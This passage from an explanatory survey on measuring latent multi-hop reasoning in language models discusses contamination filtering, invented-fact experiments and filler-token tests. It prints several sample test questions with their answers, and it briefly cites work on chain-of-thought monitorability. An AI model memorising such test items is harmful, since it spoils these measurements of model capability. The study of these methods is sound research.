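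The best evidence comes from an older kind of benchmark, in which researchers filtered out easy questions simply to make a test harder. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models as filters on four language-understanding datasets. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations and repeatedly removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, a little above chance.

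Stronger filter models left questions on which the human annotators had agreed less, which suggests that a larger share were ambiguous or mislabelled. The choice of filter also changed the models' ranking. A model tested on questions filtered with its own representations usually fell several places and never rose. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same penalty when people wrote questions to fool RoBERTa-Large, which then scored clearly below chance on them. Their models are old and their filter is more aggressive than a closed-book probe, so the drops may be smaller elsewhere, but there's no obvious reason why they would become gains.

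When answers have leaked, filtering with one model can give other models an unfair advantage. Suppose models A and B have each memorised the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions, and 350 of these are the same. Filtering with A removes all 500 that A has memorised. B has still memorised 150 of the 500 left, so it can answer 30% of them from memory, while A can answer none that way. Filtering with both models removes 650 questions and eliminates B's advantage, but a third model could still have memorised some of the remaining 350. Filtering separately for each model also removes the advantage, but then the models are tested on different questions. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models, and advise against using the filter model to judge how difficult the filtered set is.

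### What to report

Readers can't interpret a filtered score without knowing how the filter worked. A report of a filtered score should include the exact prompt, with any worked examples, and state whether the model could think before answering or decline to answer. It should also give the number of attempts per model, the randomness setting, and how many right answers it took to remove a question.

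The scoring rule needs the same care. In the bus example, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are both correct, but a strict text match would reject "Volvo" and could keep a question that the model had answered correctly. A lenient rule may instead accept a vague answer and remove a good question.

Researchers should also report how many questions the filter removed, in total and for each model and type of question. Ye and colleagues clearly describe their prompt, attempts and removal rule, and give results with and without the filter, but they don't say how many questions it removed. That number would have helped explain the strange RealTimeQA result.

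Scores from both before and after filtering are essential because the filtering rule can determine whether they rise or fall. Hidayat and colleagues first removed every MMLU question that at least one model had both leaked and answered correctly, which was 46.6% of the exam. Accuracy fell for every model they tested, as expected when a rule removes only questions that some model got right. When they removed the leaked questions regardless of whether models had answered them correctly, accuracy rose for some models, and GPT-4o overtook Gemini 2.0 Flash for first place.

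Finally, testers should rerun the closed-book probe on the questions that passed, using the same answer format and other conditions as the real test, and publish the result. In the example with 300 leaked questions, this would reveal the 8.8% that the model can still answer from memory.

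## Teaching models invented facts

Some researchers avoid filtering by testing models on invented facts, so that pretraining can't have supplied the answers. They make up people and places, train a model on statements about them, and ask it for a conclusion that follows from the statements but appears in none of them.

In an experiment by Balesni and colleagues, a model learns from separate documents that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers confirm that the model can state each fact when asked. They then ask it which city Russ's spouse was born in and require an immediate answer. No document mentions Russ together with Showing, so a model that answers such questions correctly well above chance must be combining the two facts.

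Researchers who teach a model invented facts write all the relevant text themselves, so they don't need to search a corpus to find out what the model has seen. They still run a single-hop check, but they can keep training until the model recalls nearly every fact, so the check removes few questions and doesn't favour famous entities. Every model can take the same test. Some leakage is still possible, because an invented name can hint at the answer and the teaching text can link the head entity to the answer.

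### Birth years of invented people

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, built seven tasks around people with names like XenoGlimmer and BlissfulHarbor, each with a random birth year between 1991 and 2010. In one task, a model learns that BlissfulHarbor was born in 2010 and that XenoGlimmer was born in the same year, and then has to give XenoGlimmer's birth year. Meta's Llama 2 13B had learned more than 90% of the training facts, but it scored 5.0%, the same as guessing among the 20 years. With the two facts in the prompt, it scored 100%. Across the six English-language tasks, it scored between 84.7% and 100% with the facts in the prompt and close to chance without them.

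The 5.0% is weaker evidence about combining facts than it looks. In the examples Hu and colleagues print, the model learns about shared birth years from questions that already contain both names, such as "Did XenoGlimmer and MeadowGlitter share the same birth year?" A model can learn to answer yes without learning to produce one name when given the other. When Hu and colleagues trained the model to write out its steps, it never named the right person, so it had no bridge entity to work with. Checking that a model knows a fact helps only if the check tests the fact in the direction the two-hop question needs.

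Another task gives cleaner evidence of failure. The model learned two people's birth years and had to judge whether they matched. After training to write the years down first, it recalled them correctly 90% of the time and answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. When it had to answer immediately, it scored 50.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the seventh task, the model learns a birth year under an English name and has to give it for the same name in another language. It averaged 9.6%, against 5% for guessing, and reached 18% in German. But a German name can be spelled much like the English one, as with XenoSchimmer for XenoGlimmer, so the model may have carried the year over between similar spellings. Its scores of 4.0% in Arabic and 6.5% in Hebrew, which don't use the Latin alphabet, fit that explanation.

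Even a single invented fact can be hard for a model to use. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, showing them each person 1,350 times, until the models reproduced the details with over 99% accuracy. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the second half was close to zero, but it improved when the biographies came in more varied wordings. Later experiments therefore usually teach each fact in several ways.

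### Two facts learned separately

Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains like the one from Russ to Hay to Showing. For 450 of them, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once without. These chains showed the model what kind of question to expect. For the other 243, the model saw only the single facts, and the two-hop questions were kept for the test. Each question came in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 training examples.

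The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly. On the test questions, they did well with a chain of thought but scored at chance level without one. For the two open models, the researchers also measured the probability the model gave the right city, which could reveal partial success that a right-or-wrong score would miss. Throughout training, this probability was about the same as that of a city picked at random from the other answers.

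The model might have stored the facts in the wrong order across its layers. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, runs through its layers once, from first to last. If it looks up Russ's spouse in layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But about half of the chains should have been in the right order by luck, so this can't easily explain a score at chance. Balesni and colleagues also tested this explanation by teaching the first facts only to the early layers of Llama 3 and the second facts only to later ones, and accuracy didn't improve.

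They also tried rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity partway through the network. The model learned to do this on the training questions but didn't do it on the test questions.

The names may have made the task harder. The researchers chose single-token names, so many are ordinary words. One person is called Just, another View, and a city is called Nobody. A model has to learn the new meanings despite its existing associations with the words. It evidently learned them well enough to use the facts in writing, but the old meanings could still interfere when it has to answer at once.

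### When models do combine invented facts

The first version of the paper, from 2024, called this failure "the two-hop curse". The 2025 revision has a more cautious title and reports several settings in which models succeed.

| How the model gets the two facts | Result without written steps | Could a direct link between head and answer explain a success? |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented, learned from separate documents | Chance level | No success to explain |
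| Both invented, learned from the same document | Above chance | Yes |
| Both invented, given in the prompt | Above chance | No, but the model doesn't have to recall anything |
| One invented, one natural | About 20% correct | No, in most cases |

Balesni and colleagues suggest that when Russ, Hay and Showing all appear in one training document, the model can learn to connect Russ with Showing directly. SOCRATES removes the same kind of shortcut by searching for co-occurrences. Adding irrelevant details about Russ and Hay between the two facts made little difference. Adding facts about three other chains lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten lowered it to chance, although the model still gave the right answers more probability than random ones.

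It would help to compare the model's accuracy with that of guessing among the cities in the document. If a document contains four chains, a model that has learned only which cities appeared alongside Russ will be right a quarter of the time by guessing. The results would be evidence of reasoning only if the model ranked the right city above the other three in that document, not just above cities in general.

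The strongest positive result comes from questions that combine one invented fact with one natural fact. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The researchers then asked who created her favourite language, which the model could only answer by already knowing that Martin Odersky created Scala. They repeated this with 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones, and answered roughly 20% of the combined questions correctly. If it succeeded only where it knew the natural fact, it combined the two facts in about 30% of those cases.

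Invented names can still hint at answers. In another of the paper's examples, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, where Virtanen is among the most common surnames. A model might guess her birth country from her name alone, much as it might guess that Fermi came from Rome. But nothing in her name suggests Scala, so such hints can't explain the whole result. Accuracy varied a lot between kinds of question, so the 20% average is a rough guide at best.

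Balesni and colleagues based this experiment on *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024). Feng and colleagues used the invented fact as either the first or the second step of the reasoning. In one version, the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and has to work out that people in his city speak Japanese. In the other, it learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and has to name the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple. OLMo 7B improved at both. Feng and colleagues measured how highly the model ranked the right answer among a set of options, which is easier to improve than the share of questions it gets right.

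Training only the early layers let the model use the new fact as the first step but not as the second, and training only the late layers had the opposite effect. This fits the idea that a model has to look up the first fact before the second. In further training, the model failed to learn to draw such conclusions if all the conclusions came before the facts behind them in the training text.

### Training models from scratch

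In these experiments, a model learns the invented facts after training on trillions of words. Researchers can instead train a small model entirely on invented text, so that they know everything it has seen.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, did this with up to 250,000 invented people and models of 250,000 to 15 million parameters. They wanted to infer how a model answers two-hop questions from how much it has to store. Take N people, each with R relations (such as mother or boss) to other people. Naming one person out of N takes log₂N bits, so the storage needed is:

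- store each fact once and use it for either step: N × R × log₂N
- store each fact twice, once for each step: 2 × N × R × log₂N
- store the answer to every two-hop question: N × R² × log₂N

With 1,000 people and 17 relations, these come to about 170,000, 340,000 and 2.9 million bits. Earlier work found that a well-trained transformer holds about two bits per parameter, so the model would need roughly 85,000, 170,000 or 1.4 million parameters. (This leaves out the names themselves and other personal details.)

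Johnston and colleagues found that the assumption that each fact is stored twice fitted their models best. Models that used a chain of thought needed only one copy, presumably because a model can write down the first answer and then start again from its first layer. The researchers don't regard the fit as conclusive, partly because their models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts.

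Tests on new questions supported the same account. A model could answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" only if its training included another two-hop question that started from Bob's mother and one that ended with that woman's boss. Seeing the two facts only as separate statements wasn't enough. Some very small models never learned to combine facts and memorised the two-hop answers one by one, even though combining would have worked better.

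As described earlier, Karmim and colleagues put only some of their invented people in text that combined two facts. These people formed the first of two equal groups, with every friend and enemy in the same group as the person. The researchers varied the extra text:

| Extra text about the first group | Two-hop accuracy, first group | Two-hop accuracy, second group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
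| "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford." | 2% | 2% |
| "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." | 54% | 1% |
| The same without the friend's name, in a database-style notation | 71% | 1% |
| All of these versions, in both notations | 76% | 1% |

(These are results for GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters. Without the extra text, it got 97% of the single facts right in both groups.)

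The model may have reached 76% accuracy without composing the two facts. Karmim and colleagues withheld the test questions from the later fine-tuning, but not from the pretraining text. The sentence about Marcus Halloway's friend and Ashford directly states the answer to a two-hop question, so a model that memorised it could answer without knowing who the friend is. When the extra text named Delia Crane, giving the model both facts together, accuracy was only 2%.

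Another of their results supports this. The best model answered 76% of the two-hop questions overall, but only 60% of those where it got both single facts right. If both figures cover the same questions, it did better when it had missed at least one of the facts, which makes no sense for a model that is combining them. Every version that had any success shows the same pattern. Karmim and colleagues also conclude that the text taught associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

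The clean result is therefore the 1% for the second group, whose two-hop answers appeared nowhere. It held for models up to six times larger. A Llama-style network the size of GPT-2 Small showed nearly the same pattern, with at most 78% for the first group and 2% for the second.

### Changing the network and the training objective

Results can depend on the experiment's design. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) made two separate worlds of 500 entities each. They trained models on all 10,000 single facts but on two-hop sentences only from the first world, so the models couldn't have memorised two-hop answers about the second. An ordinary eight-layer transformer got at most 1.2% of the two-hop questions about the second world right, as did two looped networks, which run the same layers twice and so don't need a second copy of each fact.

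Zhang and Chen then built looped networks that they call Baton. After the first pass, the network converts its prediction of the bridge entity into the vector it uses when that entity's name appears in a sentence. The second pass starts from this vector, so the network doesn't have to write the name out. Two of the three versions correctly answered 98 to 100% of the questions about the second world.

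When Zhang and Chen passed on the internal state itself, without first converting it into the name's vector, accuracy fell to about 2%. The network still found the right bridge entity for at least 99.9% of the questions, but the second pass couldn't use it in that form.

They had trained these networks to predict only the final answer, as most controlled studies do, whereas language models learn to predict every word. When trained to predict every word, one of the two successful versions never exceeded 1% accuracy. The other peaked at 78% on average, then fell to 49% by the end of training, with individual runs ending between 14% and 86%. It could still recall every individual fact about the second world. It also usually found the bridge entity, and inserting the correct one by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 points, so the loss was mainly in the second step.

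A model trained on every word is also trained on words it cannot predict. After "the mother of Bob's", for example, the next word might be "boss", "birthplace" or something else. Removing the effect of this randomness raised the average peak to 93% but did not prevent the decline. In one variant, the decline disappeared when Zhang and Chen stopped training on the words before the answer in two-hop sentences. They don't know why training on those words causes the decline.

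Their largest network has 6.6 million parameters, and all its sentences follow one of two patterns, so the percentages won't carry over to large models. A low score in one of these small worlds may also reflect the mix of training data as much as the network. The first world had two two-hop sentences for each fact, and doubling this didn't help the ordinary looped network, but other researchers have got such networks to generalise with about seven to thirteen per fact.

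### Two readings of the failures

Balesni and colleagues warn against two opposite mistakes. A spurious success occurs when a model seems to reason but has memorised the answer or used a shortcut. A spurious failure occurs when a model that could reason in normal conditions fails because the experiment is artificial. Invented facts are very good at preventing spurious successes, but they make spurious failures more likely.

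The failures might show a real limit, which is that a model can combine facts only if its training has already combined them, or combined other facts about the same entities. Natural facts would then seem easier because pretraining text is full of such combinations. Yang and colleagues give this explanation for the high country scores in SOCRATES. The experiments that trained models from scratch also support it. Those models saw the facts throughout pretraining and still failed, so fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation.

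The strict form of this reading doesn't fit the results on larger models, though. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen had never appeared in a two-hop question, yet Llama 3 could sometimes answer one that depended on her favourite language. It should have failed every time under the rule that Johnston and colleagues found in small models. Broad experience combining natural facts seems to help large models use a new one, at least as the first step.

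The other reading is that the failure comes from how models store invented facts. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce the word "Hay", but to find Hay's birthplace it needs Hay as an input. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the internal form suited to producing a name may be unsuitable for looking up facts about the person. A chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes the name and then reads it back.

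*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives the most direct support for this reading. Shi taught altered facts about real people, such as a new citizenship, to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models recalled 97 to 100% of the new facts but correctly answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions that depended on them. Before the change, the same models had correctly answered 51 to 54% of the corresponding questions about the original facts. Many of the wrong answers named the new country when the question asked for its head of state.

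Shi then replaced the model's internal state at the bridge with the state it has when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. Accuracy rose from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model and how it had learned the fact. Inserting the state for a wrong country gave at most 20% accuracy. The models could evidently perform the second step once the bridge was in a usable form. When Shi trained them to store new facts in that form, they answered 62–71% of the questions, more than they answered with their original knowledge.

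This training used phrases such as "the country of citizenship of" the person, which closely resemble the first half of the test question, so the result doesn't show that models would store facts this way after training on ordinary text. The bridge was also always an entity that the model had already learned a lot about. A model that has learned only two facts about someone like Hay has no established internal form to copy, so Shi's method may not help when both facts are invented.

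The form of a fact also seems to matter for knowledge from pretraining. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) assigned each continent an arbitrary animal and taught models the animal for some places but not others. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich if it can use its knowledge that both cities are in Europe. They repeated this with 70 relations and 11 models.

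The best predictor of success was how easily a simple linear classifier could read the original fact (here, the continent) from the model's internal state. Within each model, the correlation across relations was 0.87 to 0.92, or 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for recall, frequency and the size of the relation. Mehri and Schütze call facts that a model can recall but not build on "inert". These results are correlational, and the task differs from a two-hop question, but they suggest that a model can pass a single-hop check on a fact and still be unable to use it. The Copperton experiment is consistent with this, since models combined its invented facts more easily when they had learned them from indirect clues.

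Another approach teaches a model invented facts without changing its existing weights. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new symbols to a model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors that represent them. For instance, the model learned that one symbol is smaller than a second and the second smaller than a third, and then had to compare the first and third. The results were inconclusive with the minimum of training facts, but with additional examples Llama 3 8B averaged 65% across all the relations tested, compared with a baseline of 49%.

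This counts as drawing a new conclusion, but the model probably didn't do it by looking up two facts in turn. Accuracy was higher for symbols further apart in the order, although linking them fact by fact should take more steps. The model may have placed the symbols along a scale, like numbers, and compared their positions directly.

The two readings are compatible, since training on text that mentions an entity in many contexts may be what lets a model store it in a usable form. But they lead to different expectations for large models. If storage is the main problem, a large model should be able to combine two invented facts after training on enough varied text about the entities, even if no text combines those facts. Karmim and colleagues tried a small version of this by giving each person five differently worded biographies during pretraining, and it didn't work. But those biographies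 all covered the same eight details, whereas a real person appears in news stories, jokes and arguments, and isn't always the main subject.

For now, success with invented facts is much more informative about large models than failure is. The 20% result shows that Llama 3 8B can combine facts without having stored the answer. The chance-level result with two invented facts doesn't show that this model or a newer one fails to combine natural facts. Greenblatt found far higher scores for recent models on natural facts.

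## Questions designed or altered so that a stored answer does not help

If a question uses invented facts, its answer can't have appeared in pretraining. But Balesni and colleagues found that models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, perhaps because models store them differently from real ones. Researchers can instead use real facts that models know well, and design the question so that a stored answer probably doesn't exist or would be wrong.

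### Joining facts that nobody writes down together

Evans looks for examples that models seem very unlikely to have memorised, such as the Taylor Swift question. Such an example can become less useful once it is well known. His primer prints the question with its answer, so a model trained on that page could memorise the answer. Templates avoid this problem because they can generate many unlikely questions that are easy to replace.

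Ryan Greenblatt's test from January 2026 works this way, using numbers to link facts. Each question starts with a smaller question whose answer is a whole number: an element's atomic number, the age at which someone died, the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives or in its own lower house, or a piece of trivia such as how many plays Shakespeare wrote. A second template uses that number to ask for something else, such as the element with that atomic number, the state that was that number to join the union, or the winner of an Oscar, a Nobel Prize or the Miss America title in the year 1900 plus that number.

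Other templates make the chain longer. For example, a question might ask for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is the atomic number of calcium. The model has to make three hops, recalling that calcium is element 20, that Mississippi was the 20th state and that its flower is the magnolia. Some templates end in another number, such as how many counties a state has, which can be used in a fourth hop.

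It's hard to imagine anyone writing that question down before the test existed. Greenblatt relied on the oddness of the pairs and did not search any training text.

Unusual pairs don't prevent guessing, so he chose templates with many possible answers. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. He also made sure that the numbers in the middle of a chain could take many values, because a model that guessed the middle number could skip the first fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, is presumably decent at guessing but did very badly on the two-hop questions, which suggests the precaution worked.

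Greenblatt also avoided steps that a model might complete just by reading the question. People so often call Andrew Johnson the "17th US president" that a model may treat the phrase as another name for him. A question about the 17th US president's birthday would then take one step instead of two.

To check that the questions were fair, he gave them to Anthropic's Opus 4.5. It answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. The remaining errors looked like the model's mistakes rather than faults in the questions. A model with the same knowledge and perfect latent reasoning should therefore score about 97%.

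But other models may know fewer of the facts. If a model knew 90% of the facts needed at each step, it would know both facts for only about 81% of two-hop questions. A score of 60% would then mean it had combined about 74% of the pairs it knew. SOCRATES corrects for this separately for each model, but Greenblatt's scores don't.

### Scores with and without filler

The models had to answer without writing any steps. In some runs, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. The filler contains no information about the problem, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute before it answers.

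| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly at its best setting, which is not far above what guessing could achieve. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as adding filler did.

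The tester supplies the filler, so a model can't use it to write down an intermediate answer, and the result still counts as latent reasoning. But most earlier tests gave models no such help, so 46% is the fairer figure to compare with their results. It is still a large improvement over the roughly 5% that Yang and colleagues report for the best models of 2024 on the SOCRATES questions with a year as the bridge. The comparison uses those questions because most of Greenblatt's also have a number as the bridge.

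In another experiment, he gave Opus 4.5 a table of all the possible facts for each step, so that it only had to match entries. With the question and tables repeated, it answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. This suggests that the model can easily follow a chain of facts it is given, and that the difficulty lies mainly in retrieving each fact from memory.

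Greenblatt also checked whether leakage could explain the perfect scores on Leo Gao's public question about uranium and Euler. He generated new questions that each add an element's atomic number to someone's age at death. Opus 4.5 got 85.1% of them right and Gemini 3 Pro 91.5%, so both models can do this kind of sum without having seen the particular question.

Gao's harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini answered it correctly about 80% of the time with filler, but got only 36.0% of similar new questions right. Greenblatt points out that the number of faces on a cube is an unusually easy fact and a small number to add. That may fully explain the gap, although partial leakage would produce the same one.

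The Gemini scores are somewhat uncertain because Greenblatt couldn't switch off the model's reasoning. Instead, he wrote the start of each reply, showed the model 20 worked examples and marked a reply wrong if any reasoning came back with it. This unusual set-up may have lowered the scores. They would be too high if OpenRouter, the service he used to reach the model, sometimes failed to return reasoning that had taken place. He put the chance that this significantly inflated the results at slightly under 10%. Gemini's near-chance score on four-hop questions supports his estimate, since hidden reasoning should have helped there too.

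He also acknowledges that the questions lack variety, which matters a lot when comparing models. On a subset limited to states and elements, which he expected to involve more familiar facts, Opus 4 scored 52%, up from 31% on the full test, while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%, so Gemini's lead shrank from 29 points to one. He tentatively suggests that Gemini is much better at recalling award winners. If so, much of its lead on the full test reflects which facts it recalls easily, and a different mix of templates could have produced a very different ranking.

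### Later models

Models have improved since January 2026. Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps when pretraining makes them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also help.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in the year, can follow longer chains than the models Greenblatt tested. One question starts from Belgrade's airport, which is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Answering at once, Astra was right in all 20 attempts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 30% of its attempts. Other versions of the question put a description in place of a name, which adds a step each time:

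| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's falling accuracy suggests that it was working through the steps. Surnames don't vary much in length, so a model could guess the answer fairly easily, but the answer is the same in all four versions, so a fixed guess would have scored the same on each. Astra may benefit from being a looped network, like those that Zhang and Chen built, because a second pass through the layers gives it another chance to look up a fact. Many attempts at a few handwritten questions can't replace Greenblatt's percentages, but they show that his 60% is no longer a good guide to what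 the strongest models can do.

### Changing what a question means

If a question may have leaked, testers can change it so that the stored answer becomes wrong. Reasoning should then lead a model to a new answer, but a model that remembers the original question may repeat the old one. LastingBench, by Fang and colleagues, applies the same idea by making questions contradict the originals.

For the Johansson question, a tester could substitute an actress born in 1988, which changes the answer from the United States to South Korea. A model guessing from the wording would still answer "the United States". The tester has to check that the replacement changes the answer, because an actress born in 1996, the year of the Atlanta Games, would not change it.

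Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, applied this test to school mathematics. They gave 250 problems in 11 languages to three versions of DeepSeek's R1 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Even with no written reasoning, the models got around a fifth of the problems right on the first attempt in languages such as English, French and Chinese. The problems come from a well-known public collection, so the models might have remembered the answers.

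For each model and language, the researchers took the problems that the model had solved without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. They made two new versions of each problem. The first changed a single number so that the old answer was wrong, and the second reworded and reordered the text but kept the numbers and the meaning. A model that reasons should give a new answer to the first version and the old answer to the second. The table shows results for the smallest and largest models in two of the languages, again with ten attempts per problem.

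| Model and language | Old answer after number change, no written reasoning | Old answer after number change, written reasoning | Right answer after rewording, no written reasoning | Right answer after rewording, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, English | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 7B, Swahili | 52% | 19% | 45% | 35% |
| 32B, English | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |
| 32B, Swahili | 37% | 22% | 83% | 92% |

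Liu and colleagues conclude that the models remember some answers but mostly recompute them. They treat the share of old answers as an upper bound on memorisation, because about 10% of their edits left the answer unchanged. Ten attempts also give a model more chances to reach the old answer by accident. With written reasoning, the largest model's share of old answers in English is still 20%. If such reasoning mostly overrides memory, that 20% has other causes, and memory accounts for only roughly 12 of the 32 points.

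However, the measure counts only old answers. A model that gives neither the old answer nor the new one has not shown any reasoning, but it scores the same as a model that worked out the new answer. The claim that models recompute their answers would be much stronger if it included the share of altered problems they answered correctly.

The rewording results are also hard to interpret because the test included only problems the model had just solved. Some of the drop would have happened without any change to the text. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so it will often fail to solve the same problem in another ten. Asking the original questions a second time would show how much of the drop was luck.

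Success on a reworded problem does not rule out memory either. Rewording keeps the numbers and the story, so a model could recognise the problem from them. The model may also have trained on a reworded copy, since Spiesberger and colleagues found many such copies in training data.

### Hiding names and comparing with an older model

Names often trigger a stored answer, so another option is to mask them. For two-hop questions, this amounts to the incomplete-question check, because a question about "this person" gives the model nothing to reason from. Masking is more useful when the rest of the text gives the model something to judge.

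*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) tested models on 2,554 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark. The models judged each claim true or false without evidence, first as written and then with placeholders in place of names, dates and similar details. A model that has memorized the outcome should do worse on the second version.

But masking also makes any claim harder to judge. To measure that effect separately, Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims were made. That text can't contain outcomes that hadn't happened yet, so any drop in the model's score should come from lost information. If GPT-2-XL had lost 10 points and a newer model 29, for example, the extra 19 would estimate how much recall had added to the newer model's score.

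| Model | Could have read the outcomes | True claims accepted, names shown | True claims accepted, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| phi-4 | Yes | 27.7% | 3.9% |
| GPT-2-XL | Almost never | 39.4% | 68.6% |

Masking the names lowered Qwen's overall accuracy only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%. The model rejected more true claims and more false ones, and because about 68% of the claims are false, its gains on false claims nearly offset its losses on true ones. Overall accuracy therefore understates how much masking changed the model's answers.

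The method needs GPT-2-XL to lose some accuracy on true claims when the names are removed, but it accepted 29 points more of them. Subtracting its change from Qwen's gives an excess drop of 58 points, which can't be the amount of recall because Qwen accepted only 42% of the true claims before the names were removed. Lu and Setiawan instead attribute most of Qwen's 29-point drop to remembered outcomes, since removing the names did not by itself push GPT-2-XL towards "false".

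They also considered whether each model defaulted to one answer when it had less information, "false" for Qwen and "true" for GPT-2-XL. They expected such a default to affect true and false claims equally. But Qwen's confidence that a claim was true fell by 28 points for true claims and only 9 for false ones, while for GPT-2-XL the two shifts differed by less than one point.

This check is weaker than it looks because Qwen judged only about 15% of the false claims true even with the names visible, so its confidence in those claims had less room to fall. A general shift towards answering "false" would lower its confidence in true claims more, even if it had memorized nothing.

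GPT-2-XL is also a poor match for a modern model. With names visible, its accuracy was 60.6%, worse than calling every claim false. If a model understands little of a claim, masking the names removes little that it can use. A more capable model with the same 2017 cutoff could use names to judge plausibility, for example by applying what it knows about Russian medical research to a claim about a Russian vaccine. Masking would lower that model's accuracy even though it had no outcomes to remember.

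The masking software made some mistakes. It labelled COVID-19 as a person, so the claim that Russia had developed a vaccine to fight COVID-19 became a claim that some country had developed a vaccine to fight some person. Qwen was fully confident that the original claim was true and fully confident that the masked version was false. A careful reader who remembered nothing about 2020 might also have answered differently, so the change doesn't by itself show that Qwen recalled the outcome. The experiment is reasonable evidence that Qwen and phi-4 recalled some outcomes, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many.

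### Using facts newer than the training data

Wu and colleagues find the recently changed facts for AntiLeakBench using Wikidata, which records when many facts begin and end. For example, they list Lionel Messi's clubs in order and check whether a new one appears after a model's cutoff. They skip cases where the value changes back, such as a player rejoining his old club. They look for a version of the Wikipedia article from after the change and keep it if its summary names both Messi and the new club. Human checkers found at least 96.7% of the answers correct in a sample.

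The process is automatic, so anyone can rebuild the test for newer models from a current copy of Wikidata, whereas people have to write each new set of questions for LiveBrowseComp.

Wu and colleagues also made questions in the same way about facts from before the cutoff. Most models did worse on the later facts, even though they had the relevant article each time. In the multiple-choice version, one option is the outdated answer, such as Paris Saint-Germain for Messi. As the facts became more recent, Mistral Nemo's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, and its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%.

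They interpret the decline as a sign that memory had inflated scores on the older facts, but memory could equally have lowered scores on the newer ones. For facts from before the cutoff, a model's stored answer matches the article and helps. For later facts, the stored answer is still Paris Saint-Germain while the article gives Inter Miami, so memory interferes. The rise in outdated answers suggests that this conflict explains much of the decline. Questions about people and organisations that first appeared after the cutoff would avoid the conflict, because a model would have no old answer.

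The multiple-choice format also makes the multi-hop questions too easy. Their options are the right answer, "Unknown", and random answers to other questions, with no outdated answer among them. A model can often reject the random answers without connecting any documents. In one single-hop example, the choices for Messi's team include "Prime Minister of Romania". GPT-4o chose correctly on 97.9% of the multi-hop questions and 92.8% of the single-hop ones. When it had to write the answer itself, it gave exactly the expected answer to 71.5% of the multi-hop questions and 81.2% of the single-hop ones.

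### Why a cutoff date is not proof

Wu and colleagues describe their questions as strictly free of contamination, but that is true only if the stated cutoff is right and nobody knew the fact before then. Training data rarely ends cleanly on one date. Some of the models they tested began to do worse before their stated cutoffs, probably because it takes months for many sources to cover an event. A stated cutoff may also be too early, since a developer might give the date for pretraining and then use newer text in a later stage of training.

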